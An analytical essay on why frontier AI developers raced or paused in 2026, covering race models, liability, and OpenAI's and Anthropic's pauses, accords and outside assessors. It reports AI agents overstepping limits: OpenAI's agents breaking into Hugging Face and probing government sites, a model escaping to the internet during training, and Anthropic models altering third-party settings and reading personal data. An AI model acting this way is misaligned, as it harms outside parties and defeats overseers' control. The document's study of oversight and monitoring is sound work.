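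*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without any government involvement. In its model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading AI system is beyond what that research can handle. Two companies with equally advanced systems pause if they are slightly past this point but race if they are far past it. A likely reason is that a short pause is enough to make them safe in the first case, whereas in the second they would have to give up profits for a long time while the danger continued.

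If this is right, self-interest helps least when the danger is greatest, and companies would find it easier to keep an agreement to slow down if they made it early. Keeping it would also depend on their knowing how advanced their rivals are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

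*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three reasons to race: companies care less about losses in the distant future, other people bear much of the danger, and each company wants to beat its rivals. Merging all the companies into one would remove only the rivalry, because a monopolist would still care less about distant losses and would still put other people's lives at risk.

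Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race will stop only if companies have to bear the cost of a catastrophe themselves, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to make it pay. A penalty meant to stop the race therefore has to punish risky conduct before a catastrophe happens, as a fine for skipping a required test would.

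### Why the same company can be careful and careless

Firms compete by being safer in Tsoy's paper and less safe in Bueno de Mesquita's, but the results are compatible because they concern different harms. The developer with $10 billion in the earlier example might also have a model that makes 100,000 mistakes a year, each costing a customer $50,000. Those mistakes would cost $5 billion in total, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

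| | Frequent mistakes | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of a precaution that halves it | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | 60% | 2% |
| What the precaution saves the developer | $1.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Does the developer buy it? | Yes | No |

The 60% is an assumption, but it is plausible for mistakes like these. Each customer knows what went wrong and who sold the product, and can demand a refund, sue or leave. The mistakes are also frequent enough for the developer to learn from them and for an insurer to set a premium. None of this is true of the catastrophe, which may never happen and would cost 50 times what the developer owns.

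Competition can therefore improve the first kind of safety while damaging the second. With more rivals, an unhappy customer has more places to go. But each developer also has more reason to hurry, and holding back prevents less of the shared danger, since someone else may cause the catastrophe anyway.

A good record on everyday mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful about catastrophes. Many harms fall between these extremes. For example, if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model was used, but if the police did identify the developer, it could probably afford to pay for the damage.

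The effect of customer pressure depends a good deal on whether the same precautions work against both kinds of harm. If one precaution halved both the mistakes and the risk of catastrophe, the developer would adopt it to please its customers, and everyone else would be safer without paying for it. Training a model to follow instructions reliably might work like this, at least in part. Waiting two months before using a new model to build the next one would not, because the delay does nothing for a travel agency's customers and could lose the developer its lead.

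## What pressure did to frontier AI developers in 2026

Frontier AI developers came under many kinds of pressure in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, former employees criticised OpenAI in public, California sued it, and Anthropic went public. People who rely on markets would expect a careless developer to lose customers and investors. People who rely on social pressure would look for the influence of staff, the press, courts and politicians. Those who want safeguards in advance would expect developers to act late and to abandon caution once it became expensive.

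Evidence from two companies over one year is too limited to settle the question, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. But the order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic weakens its promise to pause | Competition |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A failure during testing |
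| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Its own judgement, under public scrutiny |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again, until 1 October | Its own judgement, perhaps with fear of government |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own judgement, and what customers would have thought of the model |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Politics |
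| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors | A rival's example, then politics |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Law |
| 30 November | Amodei publicises a training delay that Anthropic had disclosed to investors on 26 October | Its own judgement, and an interest in preventing theft |

### A weaker promise

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. In February it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

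Competition best explains the change, because the new condition is about competitors. Anthropic could reply that one company pausing prevents little harm if a rival carries on, and the race models imply the same. Even if that is right, market pressure weakened a safeguard.

Anthropic was nevertheless holding back its most capable model at the time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A developer can therefore show more restraint than its written policy requires, though the less the policy requires, the more easily the developer can change its mind. The restraint was also imperfect, since an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

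### The breach and the first pause

Hugging Face disclosed in mid-July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The victim therefore noticed before the developer did. Hugging Face has many staff who understand AI and computer security, and a less expert victim might have taken much longer to notice.

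On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The pause was real by OpenAI's account, and it probably cost the company something, but it didn't keep a flagship product off the market for long.

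There is little sign that customers forced OpenAI to do this. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which began just before the breach, but thezvi judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled relative to OpenAI over those months, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and Astra was impressive. If that is right, OpenAI gained ground with customers in the same quarter that its agents broke into another company.

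The breach fits Pigou's account of harm that falls on people outside a transaction, because it injured Hugging Face while customers paying OpenAI to write software lost nothing. Customers who wanted to punish carelessness also had no obviously safer company to turn to. Anthropic disclosed in filings before its share sale that four of its models had reached real outside systems during security tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that one of the models changed a third party's settings and read someone's personal data.

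Anthropic blamed an error that had left the tests connected to the internet, and said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training environments. Like OpenAI, it acted after something had gone wrong, and outsiders have only Anthropic's own account of most of the details.

OpenAI's own judgement best explains its first pause, though reporters, politicians and outside investigators were watching when it made the decision. It is hard to say how much that scrutiny mattered. OpenAI had a reason to stop even in private, because if it couldn't keep its agents inside a test, it couldn't be sure they would leave its own systems alone.

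### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again after one of its research models exploited a configuration error on 20 September and got limited internet access during training. The news site The Insider reports that training of the most capable models resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. This pause therefore lasted eleven days at most.

OpenAI says an automated monitor caught the model. The company later described a system called Control Room, which it says can stop any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that figure. If the claim is accurate, the company learned something useful from its mistakes, as Wildavsky would have hoped.

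OpenAI may have made the second pause to correct a problem, to head off government action, or both, and the public evidence doesn't settle which. The company's own monitor found the problem, which suggests that it was correcting itself. But the Associated Press linked the pause to a separate event, OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. That admission gave the company good reason to fear what the government would do next.

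The Wall Street Journal then reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and no law required it. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, apart from any danger to the public, because customers would have hated this fault. A business that asks an agent to tidy one folder does not want it to rearrange the others. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

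Shelving one version also did not stop the series. By the time thezvi reviewed Anthropic's filing a month or two later, the comparison was with an expected version 6.2.

### An accord without enforcement

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

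Politics explains the signing, though the president was hardly threatening the companies with strict rules. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes the president's post from the same month, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", in which he repeated that he would not slow AI down. Amodei and Altman had already promised on 12 September to let in outside evaluators. The accord mainly extended a weaker version of that promise to companies that hadn't made it.

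An agreement like this still gives reporters and politicians a public standard to quote when a company falls short, and it lets companies be careful with less fear that their rivals won't be. But a signatory that ignores it loses only reputation, and signatories have wide discretion in how they carry it out, as OpenAI's choice of assessors in November shows.

### Four outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models and safety work from inside the company.

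| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
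| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The survey is narrower than the one METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

These are serious organisations, and their work could turn up things OpenAI has missed. OpenAI is also allowing more scrutiny than most companies in any industry do. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is embarrassing, and Apollo is allowed to tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

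In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but finds that they fall far short of this pledge. The agreements are short trials, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is perhaps the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

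Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised the access in public. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and they regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Their grievance against the company is a reason for some caution, but the agreements' published terms support their description.

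The firings may also weaken staff pressure. Employees know more than any customer or reporter, and Amodei's Race to the Top depends on companies competing for them. But a researcher who has seen three colleagues fired after working with outsiders may say less to outsiders, whatever the real reasons were.

Sources disagree about why OpenAI signed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to sign. But OpenAI said only that the work would "also support our commitments" under the White House accord, and thezvi thinks nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

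A rival's example probably explains more. Altman made the original promise on the day Amodei published Anthropic's, and such quick imitation is the best evidence from 2026 for the Race to the Top. Working out the terms took nine weeks, and by then the promise covered less. Announcing employee-level access for evaluators is easy, but granting it is risky because outsiders who read internal messages might find trade secrets or evidence that could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

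Anthropic's arrangement had limits too. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but the public still had to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

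Assessors' independence is a separate problem. Mills reports distrust of evaluators who have close ties to AI companies and share investors or funders with them. The Information reported, for example, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An assessor whose client might one day buy it has some of the same reasons to please that client as the Gujarat auditors had to please the factories that hired them.

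### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced the four agreements. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were deceptive. He calls the company a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public, and relies on the state's unfair competition law.

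CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and called the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and openly, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has. The second claim may be true, and Anthropic's own filing supports it, but sharing a problem with other companies does little to excuse it.

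This is law acting directly on a company, but it can't explain much of what OpenAI had done by then. Both pauses were over, and GPT-6.1 Astra had already been shelved. The assessor agreements must have taken weeks to negotiate, and Balesni saw part of the bargaining before he left. OpenAI may have behaved more carefully because it expected a suit, which is how liability is meant to work. At least eight states were already suing it over the harm they say ChatGPT does to children and vulnerable adults, so it could easily have imagined another lawsuit.

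Bonta has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits it made from risky practices. Ordinary damages would depend on what Hugging Face lost, which may not be much to a company of OpenAI's size. Taking profits could make dangerous conduct expensive even when the victim's loss is small, and before a catastrophe happens. That would help because a developer can't pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

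It could also have a bad side effect. If a company's safety promises become evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. The nuisance claim should limit this effect because it doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything, but the courts have yet to decide whether either claim is sound.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. The company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. It said it did this to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors such safeguards could slow its progress and hurt its revenue.

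Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November. *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the first day of trading Amodei said the company would not let business or political pressure set the pace of development. Eleven days later he published his second essay on pacing. In it he described the delay again, this time as lasting at least six weeks, from November to January, and as intended to improve alignment as well as security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, including Amodei's assurance that no incident had prompted the decision.

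That assurance is plausible, but Anthropic had suffered several incidents in the preceding months, and they very likely had some influence on how its leaders thought about security.

The best explanation is still the company's own judgement, together with its commercial interest. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets for free what Anthropic spent a fortune to make. Guarding the weights therefore protects Anthropic's property as well as protecting the public from criminals and hostile governments, much as boiler inspections protected both workers and the factory. Alignment work is less obviously profitable, and no outsider knows how the six weeks are divided between security and alignment.

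Investors did not demand the delay and had little power to prevent it. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. A developer that was short of money, or whose shareholders could replace its managers, might have found it much harder to delay for six weeks.

OpenAI's troubles probably also meant that Anthropic lost less ground by delaying. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If OpenAI had lost four weeks, for example, a six-week delay would have set Anthropic back only two weeks relative to OpenAI. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors would predict roughly this, since companies in their model feel less pressure to hurry when a rival slows down. It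 is also consistent with the February policy, under which Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on how close its competitors are.

Public opinion may explain the announcement better than it explains the delay. Anthropic had told investors of its decision by late October. The essay appeared a few weeks before a new Congress, when, Lotz writes, calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Anthropic also faced direct criticism. Tech Trenches mentions that more than a hundred people protested and that a group of campaigners declared Anthropic was not a safe company. Amodei therefore had good political reasons to talk about restraint in November, whatever his reasons for choosing it earlier.

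### Was the delay real?

Outsiders can't verify the delay, as Tech Trenches complains. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would surely expose a fake delay. That is possible, but OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers suggests that whistleblowers at AI companies should expect to suffer for speaking out.

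The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because lying to investors in a prospectus is illegal. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of nearly everything else in the announcement, believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus supports the claim that there was a delay of more than a month, but it doesn't establish that the delay was six weeks or that it made the next model safer. The most believable voluntary restraint of 2026 is therefore credible because of disclosure rules that governments wrote long before anyone worried about AI.

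Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into making later models more capable. The company may use the model for safety research straight away. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step toward the legal limit he wants, which would be at least four times as long.

But the same piece of work can be both kinds of research. An engineer who uses the new model to find out why training runs become unstable might prevent an accident and might also make the next model better. Anthropic will decide how to classify such work, and Tech Trenches complains that the company has not committed to logging what the new model does during the two weeks or to publishing the record.

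Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it sold shares. Delaying pretraining reduces revenue only once the resulting model would have gone on sale, which may be many months later. The delay still makes sense if the aim is to slow the most dangerous part of development, and that aim doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw products it considers safe. But customers and shareholders had felt no loss by the end of November, so nobody yet knows how they would react to one.

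### Did investors reward caution?

On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Investors almost certainly did not buy because the company had slowed down, so the rise gives little reason to think that markets reward slowing down.

The shares were due to join the MSCI Global Standard Indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes have to buy any stock that joins them, and many buy around the time of the change. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday.

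There was plenty of other good news. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach about $89 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), but that would account for only a small part of Anthropic's gain. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose 8% to 12%, according to the German stock report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), and investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic. The same report accepts that nobody can show the essay caused the rise in Anthropic's shares.

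The delay had also been disclosed in the prospectus five weeks earlier, so the price should already have reflected most of its effect.

Even without these complications, the effect of a six-week delay would be too small to see in the share price. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. Even if the delay destroyed all of that, which is surely far too pessimistic, the loss would be about half of 1% of the company's value on the Friday before. Nobody could detect a loss or a reward of that size in a stock that had just moved by 11% in a day.

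Commentators disagreed about whether the news was good or bad. MarketBeat listed the delay as a negative. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN said in *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had reassured some investors about how the company develops its models, but it offered no evidence.

Anthropic's share sale is more informative. Buyers could read about the delay and about 93 pages of other risks. They still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company first suggested, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic va fi inclus pe 21 decembrie în indicele Nasdaq 100*. So a delay of more than a month did not deter them, but the price doesn't show whether they approved of it, because they were also buying one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

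MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) quotes Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who expected no material effect on revenue. He thought investors had already allowed for short delays, but said that this could change if the delays got longer. His account suggests that investors tolerated caution when they expected it to cost them little.

The shares kept rising after the index change and passed $123 on 3 December. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* partly links this to hopes that they would soon join another index, the Nasdaq 100, which Nasdaq later confirmed for 21 December. The effect of joining an index varies too much to subtract it from the rise and credit the essay with the rest. SpaceX shares, for example, fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq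 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's investors penalised it for the Hugging Face breach. By the start of December the company had cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was asking for from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. In a report summarised by MarketWatch, the Financial Times attributed the cuts to doubts about OpenAI's price and its ability to raise cash, and to Anthropic's sale of shares at a lower valuation than many had expected. The reasons it gave did not include the breach or safety more generally.

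### Quick restraint, on the companies' terms

The year can be read hopefully. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training within a month of learning what its agents had done, stopped again within days of the September incident, and held back a flagship model. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months and later put off training its successor. Both companies gave outsiders access. No AI statute required any of this. By comparison, Congress took 36 years to regulate steamboat explosions effectively. Brown and Duguid could fairly say that people were able to stop a technology that looked unstoppable, at least for a while.

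Those facts are also consistent with a less hopeful view. OpenAI paused after its agents had already escaped, and the next escape might do more damage than the first. The companies decided what counted as a pause, how long it lasted and what outsiders could check. New models kept coming out, and OpenAI's two pauses together set it back by weeks in a year when the whole industry was speeding up. Mills reports an estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and quotes critics who doubt that companies will stay cautious voluntarily when they need to earn that money back.

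The two readings are compatible, because the first is mostly about how fast pressure worked and the second is mostly about how much it achieved. Pressure produced restraint much faster than the histories of boilers or lead would suggest. But almost all of that restraint was brief, and much of it also served the developer's own interests, by keeping its agents out of its own systems, protecting its weights from theft, or keeping an unreliable product from its customers. The Mythos delay is the strongest counterexample, since it lasted months and, if Amodei is right, used up much of Anthropic's lead. Pressure achieved the least where caution would have helped outsiders but hurt the developer, as with giving assessors full access.

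The companies seem to doubt that pressure is enough. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei made his own proposals for a law in November. Established companies may gain from rules that burden newcomers, so their requests don't prove that a law is needed. But Anthropic also gave investors a reason to want one. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company can therefore be harmed by a careless rival's accident, and it can't make that rival careful by itself.

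Anthropic had told investors much the same about slowing down. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would bring in evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. But the prospectus also disclosed the training delay, which applied only to Anthropic, and a month later the company added its 14-day waiting period. It was therefore willing to do a little more alone than that reading suggests. Amodei says he will postpone training again in January if the work isn't finished. The policy Anthropic adopted in February doesn't require this if OpenAI has caught up by then.
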